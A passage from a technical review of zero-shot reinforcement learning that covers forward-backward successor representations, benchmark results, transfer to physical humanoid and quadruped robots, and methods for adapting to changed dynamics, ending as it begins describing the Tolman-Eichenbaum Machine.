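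The model-free competitors were also at a disadvantage because they learned one goal at a time. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary Q-learners that receive the goal as an input and train on several goals. The values for different goals together constrain where each action can lead, so the researchers searched for the transitions that best explained those values. In a four-room maze, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from agents trained on one goal when moves involved no chance, four goals when wind disturbed the moves, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

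Letcher and colleagues also tested whether such recovered knowledge was good enough to plan with. They trained an agent to bring the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to four positions, extracted the agent's implicit model of the arm, and planned with that model. The resulting policies were close to optimal for new goals, including target speeds, for which the agent had never been rewarded. The agent could not produce these policies by itself, since extraction and planning were separate steps, but its ordinary values already contained the necessary information about the arm's dynamics.

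## Large pre-trained agents on benchmarks and robots

The agents in the small-maze experiments could keep a separate entry for every square, but a walking robot can't do this for its states because its joints move through a continuous range of angles and speeds. Researchers have trained agents with such bodies to predict their own futures under many policies before giving them any reward. Once given a reward function, the agent must act on it immediately, without further training or planning. This is called *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, and it is a form of goal transfer because only the reward is new. The tasks are much harder than those in the mazes, and the agents are usually held to a higher standard, the performance of an agent trained on that same reward.

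### Two networks and a task code

The best-known method of this kind is the *forward-backward representation*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021. It approximates the *successor measure*, the version of M for continuous spaces, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to any region of the state space. No table could hold this, so the method trains two neural networks and multiplies their outputs:

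M(s, a, s′) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] ρ(s′)

The left side is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy with code z. The forward network F describes where the agent is heading, and the backward network B describes s′ as a place to end up. Each produces a list of d numbers, usually between 50 and a few hundred. ρ (rho) is the share of the training data that s′ makes up. The *task code* z is also a list of d numbers, and every code has its own policy:

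π(s, z) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

For a new reward r, the agent calculates the code as an average over the states in its data:

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

The value of an action is the sum of future visits multiplied by rewards. If we replace M with the product of the two networks, ρ turns this sum into an average over the data:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · E[r(s′)B(s′)] = F(s, a, z) · z

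For this code, F · z is therefore the value of the code's own policy, which already takes the action with the highest value in every state. A policy that is always greedy with respect to its own values cannot be improved, so this one is the best policy for r if the approximation is exact.

In the line of three states, suppose that the agent can go left, go right or stay, that γ is 0.5, that each state makes up a third of the data, and that C has a reward of 1. Let B give each state its own coordinate, so that B(A) = (1, 0, 0). The code is then z = (0, 0, ⅓). Visits are counted from the next state onwards. If the agent goes right from A and keeps going, its expected discounted visits to the three states are (0, 1, 1). F is three times this, (0, 3, 3), so F · z is 1. If the agent first stays in A for a step, the visits are (1, 0.5, 0.5) and F · z is 0.5, so it chooses to go right.

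This version needs as many numbers as there are states, but far fewer can be enough. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, give the example of a ring of states where the agent can step left or right. Two features, the cosine and sine of a state's angle, are enough for a ring of any size. If the agent uses the goal's two features as its code, the reward at each state is the cosine of the angle between that state and the goal. This reward rises towards the goal from both sides, so the agent can reach any state on the ring. The two features are also the broadest waves among the eigenvectors of a random walk on the ring, like those in the eigenvector theory of grid cells.

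As with successor features, the policies are exactly right only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. F is a set of successor features for a rescaled version of B. With successor features, a designer has to choose the basic features first, but the forward-backward method learns them together with the predictions. It also learns a policy for every code, while Barreto and colleagues' agent chose among a short list of stored policies.

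Training uses recorded steps from a state s to a state s′ and minimises

E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)·B(s′)]

Here s⁺ is a random state from the data, a′ is the action that policy z would take in s′, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that serve as fixed targets. The first part makes the prediction for a random state agree with the discounted prediction one step later. The second part raises the prediction for the state that actually came next. Together they give the temporal-difference rule for M without requiring ρ to be known. The programme draws z at random throughout training, so the networks learn a family of policies. An additional term keeps the features in B uncorrelated and on the same scale. Robots can choose from infinitely many actions, so a third network learns to output the action that maximises F · z.

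### A new reward for a simulated walker

Suppose a simulated two-legged walker has finished pre-training and the new task is to run. The experimenters take 10,000 states from the recorded data and label each with its reward, which is high when the body is upright and moving fast. The backward network turns each state into a list of 50 numbers. The experimenters multiply each list by its state's reward and average the results to get z. At every step, the policy network receives the walker's current state and z, and outputs the forces at the joints. No network's weights change. If the task is instead to reach a particular state, z is the backward network's output for that state.

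Touati and colleagues tested this procedure on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. The agents had to reach 20 goals in a maze, make the walker stand, walk, run and flip, make a cheetah-like body walk and run in both directions, and make a quadruped stand, walk, run and jump. The agents learned from three sets of recordings that other programs had made while exploring without task rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary model-free agent on the same recordings with each task's rewards included.

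The forward-backward agent reached 81% of the yardstick agent's score on average, and 85% with the best set of recordings. It had not trained on any of these rewards, while the yardstick agent had trained separately on each one.

Touati and colleagues also tested ten kinds of successor features, each built on basic features from a different source. Only *Laplacian eigenfunctions*, which change as little as possible from one step to the next while staying uncorrelated across the data, worked reliably, with an average of 74%. Features from standard representation learning, such as those from networks that compress a state and reconstruct it, did well on some tasks and badly on others.

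The maze shows why a good description of a state may be a poor basis for planning. The state is the agent's coordinates, x and y, which the compressing networks reproduced. But a weighted sum of x and y increases steadily in one direction, so it can reward going north-east but not stopping at a point in the middle. The agents with these features failed to reach the goals.

Touati and colleagues also explain why compressing long-range predictions can work better than compressing single-step ones. A physical body hardly moves in a fraction of a second, so in a table of its one-step transitions, each state leads roughly to itself, and no small set of patterns dominates. Over longer periods, fine differences fade, and a few dozen features can capture the broad ones that remain.

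They call their experiments small-scale, and none of the environments involved chance. The quadruped tasks were a weak test of the features, because even those from an untrained random network did well on them.

### Benchmark scores in 2026

TD-JEPA, which Marco Bagatella and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is one of the main newer competitors. It learns a compressed description of states and predicts the descriptions of the states that each policy will reach. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the forward-backward method on 16 tasks from ExORL, the collection that also supplied the 2023 recordings. TD-JEPA averaged 553 out of 1,000, and the forward-backward agent averaged 593. TD-JEPA did badly on the four tasks that involve moving a point through a maze, but on the 12 tasks with walking and running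 bodies it averaged 619, compared with about 570 for the forward-backward agent.

The ranking also depends on who runs the comparison. Tang and colleagues published a comparison of eight methods in November 2026 that shares seven tasks with the earlier table. Both methods scored much lower in the newer comparison.

| Task | Forward-backward, Asadulaev and colleagues | Forward-backward, Tang and colleagues | TD-JEPA, Asadulaev and colleagues | TD-JEPA, Tang and colleagues |
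|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 876 | 621 | 900 | 387 |
| Walker, walk | 922 | 506 | 823 | 384 |
| Walker, run | 454 | 194 | 364 | 112 |
| Cheetah, walk | 544 | 251 | 635 | 293 |
| Cheetah, run | 125 | 43 | 190 | 66 |
| Cheetah, walk backward | 926 | 663 | 984 | 312 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 240 | 125 | 334 | 69 |

The gap is just as wide on OGBench, a newer benchmark with long routes and object manipulation. When controlling a four-legged body in a large maze, the forward-backward agent succeeded 68% of the time in one paper and 25% in the other. In a task that requires moving a cube, the figures were 31% and 2%. Differences in the recordings, network sizes or length of training might explain this. Results for the same method vary more between papers than results for rival methods usually do within one paper, so a small lead in a single table is weak evidence that one method is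 better.

The 2023 finding about Laplacian features did not hold in this comparison either. Tang and colleagues found that these features had the second-lowest average on the walker, 228 compared with 400 for the forward-backward agent. On the cheetah, a simplified forward-backward method averaged 378 and the full one 271. The simplified method makes predictions only for the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once. Learning predictions for a whole family of policies is therefore not always worth the extra difficulty.

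Tang and colleagues also measured performance in three small worlds where they could calculate the best possible return. They scored each agent on a scale where 0% matches the return of the policy that collected the data and 100% matches the best possible return. On the first set of tasks, the forward-backward agent scored 93% in an open grid and 77% in a maze of four rooms. In a taxi task that combines driving, picking up and delivering, it scored −23%, worse than the policy that collected the data.

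One weakness lies in how these agents practise. Most methods draw task codes at random from all directions in a space with d dimensions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that a body can produce only a limited range of behaviour, and a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to that range. Almost every policy then earns about the same reward, so the agent has little to learn from. They prove that the average variance in return between policies is

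(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how widely the possible behaviours spread in each direction. Extra dimensions in which the body can do nothing new add nothing to the sum but increase d.

Bendib and colleagues instead derive codes from the recordings. They take a stretch of movement, add up its discounted features and rescale the result, so each code corresponds to something the body has actually done. This raised zero-shot scores by 20% on average and improved results in 13 of 15 combinations of method and environment. On the cheetah and the walker, performance with ordinary random codes had almost collapsed by d = 750, while the new codes still worked fairly well at 1,000. Mixing some random codes back in generally made the agents worse.

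The improvement comes with some loss of generality, because behaviour that is possible but rare in the recordings will also be rare in practice. The benchmark's test tasks, such as walking and jumping, suit codes drawn from real movement, so the 20% gain may not carry over to stranger rewards.

### Planning and encoded rewards

A model-based agent, whose learned dynamics are often called a *world model*, can also respond to new rewards. It must plan for every task, so it falls outside the strict definition of zero-shot learning, but it has less to learn. Touati and colleagues observe that one-step transitions are the same for every policy, whereas a forward-backward agent has to summarise the distant future separately for each policy.

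Other methods train an agent on large numbers of randomly generated rewards. One network learns to turn a reward function into a code, and a policy learns how to act given each code. These methods do not require rewards to be weighted sums of features, but how well they work depends on how closely the random rewards resemble the real ones.

Bendib and colleagues argue for successor methods partly because they need little computation to use, since finding the code often takes only a simple regression. This is an advantage for a robot that must react at once. But their comparison, those of Asadulaev and Tang, and the small-maze studies all leave out agents that plan with a world model. The benchmarks therefore help to choose between predictive methods, but they cannot show whether long-range predictions are more worthwhile to learn than a good model of single steps.

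### Searching for a better code

A pre-trained agent may contain a good policy for a task and still fail because the formula for z selects a different one. Asadulaev and colleagues demonstrate this with a point that moves around a ring-shaped area. The formula averages over recorded states, most of which lie near the ring's inner edge. When the two networks are only approximately right, z fits the reward best where there is the most data, even if the important rewards are elsewhere. For example, the z computed for a cross-shaped reward produced a smooth blur.

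Their remedy uses the agent's predictions to correct its code. For any candidate z, they estimate how much more often its policy would visit a state and action than the recordings do:

w(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) W · B(s, a)

The weight w is the average of F over the possible starting points. Multiplying each recorded reward by w and averaging the results estimates how much reward the policy would collect, without running it. The method then keeps the networks fixed and adjusts z in small steps to raise this estimate, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving z far from its original value.

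On ExORL this increased the average score from 593 to 627, or about 6%. Asadulaev and colleagues report a gain of 10%, but they average the percentage gains of the individual tasks, so a rise from 125 to 190 on one hard task has a large effect on their figure. On OGBench the success rate rose from 45% to 47%, and the original code did better in three of the eight environments. More steps of adjustment tended to lower the score, probably because the search began to exploit errors in the estimate.

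Two methods from 2025 try candidate codes in the environment. LoLA runs the policy for a few steps, adds the agent's prediction of what would follow, and shifts z towards codes that do well. ReLA trains a small extra network to predict the rewards that the features miss. LoLA averaged 617 and ReLA 586 on the same ExORL tasks, so trying codes in the environment did not guarantee a better result than calculating them from recordings.

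Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem in distance. They suspect that learned successor measures are accurate over short ranges and get worse over long ones. Their agent therefore chooses an intermediate state w, heads for it, and switches to another policy when it arrives. To compare candidates for w, it needs to know how much the journey discounts later rewards, which depends on how long the journey takes. They prove that the successor measure already contains the answer:

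expected discount on arrival = M(s, w) / M(w, w)

Both entries refer to the policy that heads for w. In the original table for three states in a line, the entry for C is 0.5 in the row for A and 2 in the row for C. Their ratio is 0.25, the correct discount for a two-step journey when γ is 0.5. The value of going through w is then the value of heading for w plus this discount times the advantage of switching on arrival. The resulting agent did better than versions without intermediate states and matched the leading hierarchical methods on goal-reaching tasks.

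All these methods begin with labelled states, so someone must know a state's reward without the agent visiting it, which is impossible if the reward is, for example, a user's reaction. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) instead has the agent find the rewards by acting. After each step, the agent updates its estimate of the right code from the rewards so far. It then chooses the code with the highest sum of estimated return and a bonus for visiting features it is still uncertain about. If each feature marks one part of a room, the agent's uncertainty about a part falls as it visits that part more often.

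The agent thus uses its pre-trained policies for exploration as well as for the final task, and doesn't waste time on differences that its features cannot represent. But Bagot and colleagues have so far tested the idea only in a grid of 81 squares. Even there, searching for the best code by gradient descent gave unstable results, so the agent compared random samples of codes instead.

### From a simulated humanoid to a real one

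Random exploration rarely gets a humanoid body to walk, because most sequences of movements make it fall. Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta addressed this in 2025 with Meta Motivo, a forward-backward agent that controls a simulated human body. The agent receives 358 numbers describing its body and outputs 69 that control its joints. While it trains in the simulator, a second network compares its movements with recordings of people. The agent receives extra reward when this network cannot distinguish the two, which steers both its exploration and its style towards human movement.

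An operator can give such an agent a task as a reward function, a pose or a recorded movement. The agent converts a reward function into a code with the usual average, and a pose with the backward network. For a recorded movement, it keeps recalculating the code from the next few frames. The same set of policies can therefore follow a dance, hold a pose or walk backwards to earn a reward.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 controllable joints. The agent trained entirely in simulation for about 192 million steps, or roughly 44 days of movement at 50 steps a second. Its human motion data consisted of 40 recordings from a public dataset, about two and a half hours in total.

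A real robot cannot sense everything available in a simulator, such as the exact speed of its body. The policy therefore received only the signals available on the robot, with a short history, while the networks that evaluated it during training had full information. The researchers also varied the simulated masses, friction and sensor noise, and pushed the robot at random. They penalised slipping feet and movements near the joint limits. Removing these penalties barely changed the scores in simulation but left the real robot highly unstable.

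The table below gives the results in simulation. The two errors measure the distance between the robot's joint angles and the target angles, so lower is better. The maximum reward is 500.

| Version and test | Error following motions | Reward | Error holding poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, fixed physics | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
| Robot's own sensors, varied physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
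| Robot's own sensors, second simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |
| Second simulator, motions and poses from another dataset | 1.03 | Same tasks | 1.47 |

Preparing the agent for the real world hardly affected how well it followed motions, but it reduced rewards by 26%. Part of the problem was again the code. The formula calculated it from a random sample of the agent's experience, and different samples led to different policies. A few of these policies failed badly even at standing still. An agent with 1,024 numbers in its code also earned less reward than one with 512. When the researchers searched directly for better codes on selected tasks, the larger agent matched or outperformed smaller ones, so it had learned the right behaviour but the formula had not found the code for it.

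Li and colleagues measured the real robot's error on six motions, including two dances, fast walking and marching. The error averaged about 1.15, compared with 0.80 for the same motions in simulation. They describe the difference as only 0.0117 radians per joint, or less than one degree, but they calculate this by dividing by the number of joints. The correct divisor for this kind of error is the square root of that number, which gives a typical error of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation. The robot also started in a random pose, which accounts for some of the gap.

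The other hardware tests have no success rates. In demonstrations, the robot walked at commanded speeds, sat, crouched and raised its arms. It walked backwards with raised arms when the operators added the rewards for the two behaviours. When the operators asked for an impossible pose, it settled into a similar one it could hold. It stayed upright after kicks and hard pushes, and when someone pulled it to the floor, it stood up and returned to its pose.

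Li and colleagues also ran GMT, a controller built to follow motions, in the same simulator. Its error was 2.24 on the motions from BFM-Zero's training set and 1.91 on those from the other dataset, about twice BFM-Zero's error, and it had used 34 times as much experience. However, GMT cannot get up from the ground, and the tests included movements on the floor, which raised its error. Li and colleagues describe the two as comparable in accuracy. They did not train a separate agent for each reward, so it is unknown how much performance is lost on a G1 by using one general agent. Touati and colleagues were able to determine this for the simulated walker.

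### A quadruped without recordings

Large datasets of human movement exist, but there is little comparable data for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a forward-backward agent for the Unitree Go2 quadruped without any recordings of movement. When the agent explored with random codes, it kept to a narrow range of speeds and dragged its feet. A penalty for dragging improved the gait but made exploration even narrower, probably because the robot could avoid the penalty by standing still.

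Hu and colleagues then made the agent seek out what it had rarely done. A separate network estimated how common each speed was in the agent's experience so far (its density). The agent picked past states with probability proportional to 1/density² and used their codes as its next goals, so a speed ten times rarer than another was a hundred times more likely to become a goal. The agent chose 80% of its codes this way and the rest at random.

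This agent had the highest average on 17 tasks that required particular speeds, mainly because it did well at high speeds. On tasks that required tilting the body, it scored about the same as a version that picked past states without regard to rarity, but that version learned faster. The new agent was better at extreme angles and worse at small ones, which random exploration already covered well.

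The policies worked on the physical robot without further training. Operators used a joystick to make it walk forward with its body tilted by 15 degrees, or turn while keeping its height at 32 centimetres. These hardware tests were again demonstrations rather than measurements. The researchers also helped the agent by telling it what to vary. It sought out rare speeds when the test tasks concerned speed, and rare angles when they concerned angles. An agent that had to seek variety in all aspects of its state would face a much larger search, and estimates of rarity become less accurate as the number of aspects grows.

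### The same body and the same physics

Outside neuroscience, these robots are the strongest evidence that an agent can reuse predictive representations. With one set of network weights, the physical G1 robot followed rewards that its designers had not used in training. This is a much stronger demonstration than moving the food in a grid. The forward-backward method also learns a different prediction for every code, which addresses the concern from the small mazes that predictions tied to one old policy will mislead the agent.

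This success does not support the claim that successor representations help where deep learning fails, because BFM-Zero is itself a deep-learning system, with about 440 million adjustable weights and the same kind of training as other modern agents. Much of its skill also comes from human recordings, penalties and varied physics. Li and colleagues did not test a version that kept all of these but replaced the forward-backward part, so their results cannot show how much the predictions contributed.

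The agents also did not transfer their knowledge to a new body. To show that their method worked for another humanoid, the Booster T1, Li and colleagues kept the training settings they had used for the G1. But they trained a new policy on movements they had adapted to the T1, rather than reusing the predictions learned for the G1.

Even a modest change to the G1 itself could make the original code fail. When the researchers fixed a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg, the code from the usual formula left it unstable, and it hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better code in simulation, repeatedly trying many codes and sampling new ones around the most successful. With the new code, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. None of the network weights had changed, so the agent could already produce a suitable policy, but it needed new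 experience to find it.

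## Tests in which layout or dynamics change

The weight on the G1's torso changed the robot's dynamics but not its task. This kind of change is harder for a successor representation than a new reward, because every prediction it stores depends on the old dynamics. In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) state that their predictions depend on both the transitions and the policy, and they hold the transitions constant throughout.

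A new wall makes predictions wrong for every route that used to pass through that spot, as the blocked passage did in the maze with four exits. A heavier body changes every step slightly, and these changes add up. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) prove in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* that if at most a share ε of the probability moves elsewhere at each step, at most a share γε/(1 − γ) of the discounted visits moves to other states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, a 1% change per step can therefore redirect up to 49% of the visits.

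### Retraining and switching maps

Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to carry successor features from one maze to another in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a target using only its camera images. They then moved it to a maze with extra walls and, in a second test, between two mazes with different object and target positions. Each time, they kept the network weights from the old maze and continued training in the new one.

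A robot that used successor features and started with its old weights learned much faster than one that started from scratch. But a deep Q-network that also started with its old weights learned about as fast, so the gain came from the trained weights and not from the successor features in particular.

The successor features preserved the old skill better than the Q-network did. After the second move, the retrained Q-network reached the target in its original maze in 4 of 50 trials. The successor-feature robot succeeded in all 50, taking about 14 steps on average, compared with 10 for a planner that knew the maze. The robot had kept its old predictions and learned to convert its new image features into the old ones. A saved copy of the old Q-network would also have preserved the skill, but would have needed more memory.

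Zhang and colleagues also transferred a network from a simulated maze to a real one, where a wheeled robot used a depth camera. This again shortened training, but the network's old predictions did not work in the real maze without retraining, which took the equivalent of about eight hours of real experience.

Madarasz tested an agent that switches between several stored successor maps instead of retraining them. Most of the tests changed the rewards, and one simulation also blocked a route. Its maze, copied from an experiment with rats, had three possible goals. Two routes led to the central goal, and the simulation blocked one of them whenever that goal held the reward.

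When the agent took the blocked route, the rewards it expected along the way did not appear. It inferred from this that another map applied, and switched to the other route. An agent using generalised policy improvement struggled because it first had to learn a policy for getting around the barrier.

The agent's ability to infer which map applied made the difference here. None of its maps adapted to the barrier, but one happened to contain a route that was still open. The method therefore works only if a suitable route is already stored, and it detects a barrier only through missing rewards.

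### One set of predictions for many mazes

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that training an ordinary forward-backward agent on many layouts can make it worse at handling a new one. In the paper's introductory example, different doors are open in different episodes, and the agent observes only its coordinates. Its recordings therefore include both successful and failed attempts to pass the same door. Nothing in the agent's input explains the difference, so the training rule treats it as chance and averages the possible futures.

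Suppose that a goal worth 1 lies just behind a door that is open in half of the training mazes, and that γ is 0.9. The averaged predictions describe a door that gives way at random on half of all attempts. If x is the value of pushing at it, then

x = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x), so x ≈ 0.82

A five-step detour is always open and worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the agent prefers to push at the door. This is the right choice in half of the mazes, but in the other half the door never opens and the agent pushes at it forever. Bobrin and colleagues found much the same behaviour in a larger maze, where the ordinary agent's policy led straight into walls.

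The averaging also makes the policy codes inconsistent with each other. After training on a single layout, most randomly drawn codes favoured the same action at a particular position, the one that led towards the open door. The codes favoured different actions after training on a mixture of layouts, and the resulting policy was poor even in layouts from the training set.

Bobrin and colleagues also prove a limit on the agent's loss:

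loss ≤ 3R/(1 − γ) × (εₖ + Δ)

R is the size of the largest reward. εₖ is the smallest error that a single pair of networks can achieve across k environments, and Δ is the additional error from imperfect training. Adding an environment can never reduce εₖ, although its data may reduce Δ. The proof covers only the k training environments, so it provides no guarantee for a new one.

### Recognising the maze from recent steps

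The first remedy, Belief-FB, adds a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to infer which environment the agent is in. The transformer receives an unordered set of recent steps, without rewards, and compresses them into a list of numbers, h. During training, another network uses h, along with the current state and action, to predict the next state, so h comes to contain whatever distinguishes one environment's dynamics from another's.

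The forward network then receives h with the task code. The backward network does not receive h, because including it made the results worse. In a new environment, the agent first calculates h from one recording of random exploration. No weights change. In the door example, a recording that includes a failed push would let the forward network predict that the door stays shut.

The second remedy, Rotation-FB, keeps this network and also changes the codes the agent practises with, drawing them from a region around h instead of from all directions. Environments with different dynamics then have separate regions of codes, so learning a policy for one is less likely to disturb the policies for another. According to a second theorem, the limit on the loss then depends on the size of the largest cluster of environments, not on the total number of environments. But the theorem assumes that each cluster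 has its own network parameters, whereas Rotation-FB shares its networks between clusters.

Bobrin and colleagues tested both methods in four kinds of environment:

- In a grid of four rooms, the positions of the walls and doors varied. The agents trained on 30 layouts and faced 20 new ones.
- A point moved continuously through random mazes, again with 30 layouts for training and 20 for testing.
- A four-legged "ant" had to walk forward in wind. It trained with 16 wind directions from three quarters of the circle, and the four test directions came from the remaining quarter.
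- In a scene from OGBench, friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the test.

Each cell in the table below gives the score under dynamics from training, followed by the score under new dynamics. HILP is another pre-trained agent based on successor features. The agent "with labels" is a forward-backward agent that received a label identifying its environment.

| Agent | Four rooms | Point in maze | Ant in wind | Friction |
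|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| With labels | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

Rotation-FB did best under new dynamics in all four tests. Bobrin and colleagues write that the ordinary forward-backward agent does no better than random movement in the two mazes. By their scores, it did slightly better than that in the new four-room layouts, where random movement reached only 0.05. In the new winds, the agent and random movement both scored 250.

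The agent with labels had the highest scores under familiar dynamics, so one forward network can hold good predictions for many environments as long as its input identifies the current one. Under new dynamics the agent failed almost completely, because an unfamiliar label contains no information about where the walls are. Success in new mazes therefore depended on the network that inferred h. The forward network's task was still difficult, since it had to turn a description of an unfamiliar maze into long-range predictions.

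Further tests support this interpretation. The agents did badly when the exploratory recording was shorter than one full episode of 100 steps, but longer recordings brought no further benefit. Adding training layouts improved performance up to about 25 layouts. For the ant, the values of h lay on a circle in the order of the wind directions, with the four new directions in the correct positions.

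The method needs data from the relevant part of the environment before it can adapt. In a large building, a random walk might never reach the door that has shut, and Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration could fail in more complex environments. Scores also fell by about a third in the new mazes, even though the agents had already learned the coordinate system and only the walls had moved.

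### Heavier bodies

Changes in weight or friction are often less disruptive than a moved wall. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) trained forward-backward agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping (resistance to movement) set to 0.5 or 1.5 times their normal values. They tested the agents at the normal values, which lie between the two training settings, and at double the normal values, which lie outside the training range. One agent saw only the current state, while the other used a recurrent network to summarise its last 32 observations and actions.

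| Body | Normal values, no memory | Normal values, memory | Double values, no memory | Double values, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 476 | 453 | 369 | 586 |
| Quadruped | 551 | 767 | 333 | 704 |
| Walker | 637 | 635 | 316 | 478 |

At normal values, the agent without memory did as well on the cheetah and the walker as an agent trained directly on those dynamics. Averaging may even have helped here, because the mean of a light body and a heavy one is a normal body, but averaging two mazes with different open doors gives a layout that the agent will never encounter.

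With the values doubled, the agent without memory lost half its score on the walker, and memory made a large difference on all three bodies. Since both agents learned the same kind of long-range prediction, the improvement came from the memory, from which the agent can infer how the body responds to its actions. The form of the memory also mattered, since a simpler agent that received its last four observations and actions side by side did worse than the agent without memory in five of the six comparisons.

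These methods need training data from several different bodies or environments, which may be expensive to collect. Agrawal and colleagues use data from only one. They leave the pre-trained forward-backward networks unchanged and choose the policy code more cautiously. Their agent learns its task from an expert's demonstrations, and the usual method picks the code whose policy imitates the expert best on average. They instead pick the code that does best when a hypothetical adversary shifts a limited share of the expert's visits towards states where the imitation is worst. A second version allows only shifts that some change in the dynamics could produce, which makes it less pessimistic but requires more computation.

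Both versions clearly outperformed the usual choice of code when the dynamics changed in three simulated environments. The agent selects an existing policy that can tolerate a range of changes, without identifying what has changed, much as the search for a new code found a stable pose for the G1 with the weight. A cautious policy of this kind suits slippery floors and worn joints better than new walls. With γ = 0.98, the limit on redirected visits passes 100% once ε exceeds about 2%, a far smaller change than a shut door makes.

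### Planning with single steps

A model-based agent instead learns the result of each single step and uses this to plan. In principle, this gives it an advantage in a new layout, because moving along an open corridor works the same way wherever the corridor leads.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Their planner compresses each observation into a list of numbers and learns how an action changes that list. To reach a goal, it simulates many sequences of actions, looks for one whose predicted states come close to the goal, and plans again after every step. They tested it against four agents that had learned to reach given goals, and against HILP. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024), which introduced HILP, explains its connection to successor features. HILP places states in a space where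 the distance between them reflects the number of steps from one to the other, and predicts future movement through this space.

In a fixed pair of rooms, HILP outperformed the planner. With good training data, HILP reached the goal in 100% of trials and the planner in 80%. When none of the recorded routes went through the door between the rooms, HILP still reached 100%, while the planner fell to 34%. But when Sobal and colleagues trained the agents on some maze layouts and tested them on others, only the planner solved the task. Its performance also declined least as the test mazes became less like the five training mazes.

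This is good evidence that single steps transfer better to new layouts, at least compared with a successor method with no special means of recognising a new layout. The planner was not compared with Belief-FB or Rotation-FB, which were designed to fix this weakness.

An explicit model does not guarantee transfer either. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tested two agents that learn such models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, by moving a familiar layout to a different region of space. The walls, actions and rewards stayed the same within the layout, so a model of local movement should have remained valid. Agents that observed their position and direction were more sensitive to the move the further it took them, while those that observed distances were much more stable. The coordinates had tied even the agents' knowledge of single steps to one place.

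One-step models can also use recent experience to recognise new dynamics. *Scaling to Adapt*, a paper from 2026, trained a model on small grid worlds that each had one special rule, then tested it on worlds that combined two. The model predicted the next state correctly 31.6% of the time without recent experience, and 69.3% of the time when given 256 example steps from the new world, with no change to its weights. When the researchers paired the example steps with the wrong outcomes, accuracy fell to about 29%, so the model was using the link between actions and outcomes.

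In worlds with an unfamiliar kind of gate, the examples raised overall accuracy but lowered it when the gate should have blocked the agent. The model had never learned to interpret such examples, and it often predicted that the agent would pass straight through, much like the forward-backward agent with its averaged door.

Stored long-range predictions alone were enough for the cheetah and the walker at normal values, which lay between the values used in training. The other successful agents that relied on such predictions retrained them, switched between them, chose cautiously among them or added a component that recognised the new situation. The predictions made agents faster, since an agent that has identified its surroundings can act without searching through possible futures. Nobody has yet measured how much this helps in a new maze, although Bobrin and colleagues have most of what such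 a test would need. Their training includes a network that uses h to predict the next state, and a planner could use that network in the same mazes with the same exploratory recording. If the planner matched Rotation-FB, the long-range predictions would be saving computation but not improving transfer.

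## Architectures that store structure separately from content

When Bobrin and colleagues moved the walls of a maze, every position kept its coordinates, so the agent always knew where it was. Other research starts from the reverse situation, where space works as before but everything in it is in a new place. A stored successor table is no use here. The agent has to know how moves combine, for example that a step east and then a step west lead back to the same place, and it needs a separate memory for what it has found where.

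### A position code and a fast memory

In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020), which followed a shorter paper in 2018, Whittington, Muller and colleagues built a neural network with these two parts. They named it after Tolman and Howard Eichenbaum, a neuroscientist who studied the role of the hippocampus in memory. The network receives a sequence of observations and actions, such as "banana, north, tree, east, book", but never a map or its location. It must predict each observation before it arrives.

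The network keeps a *position code*, g, which is a pattern of activity across 120 units. Each action a has its own table of learned weights, Wₐ. In simplified form, taking the action changes the code to

g′ = Wₐg

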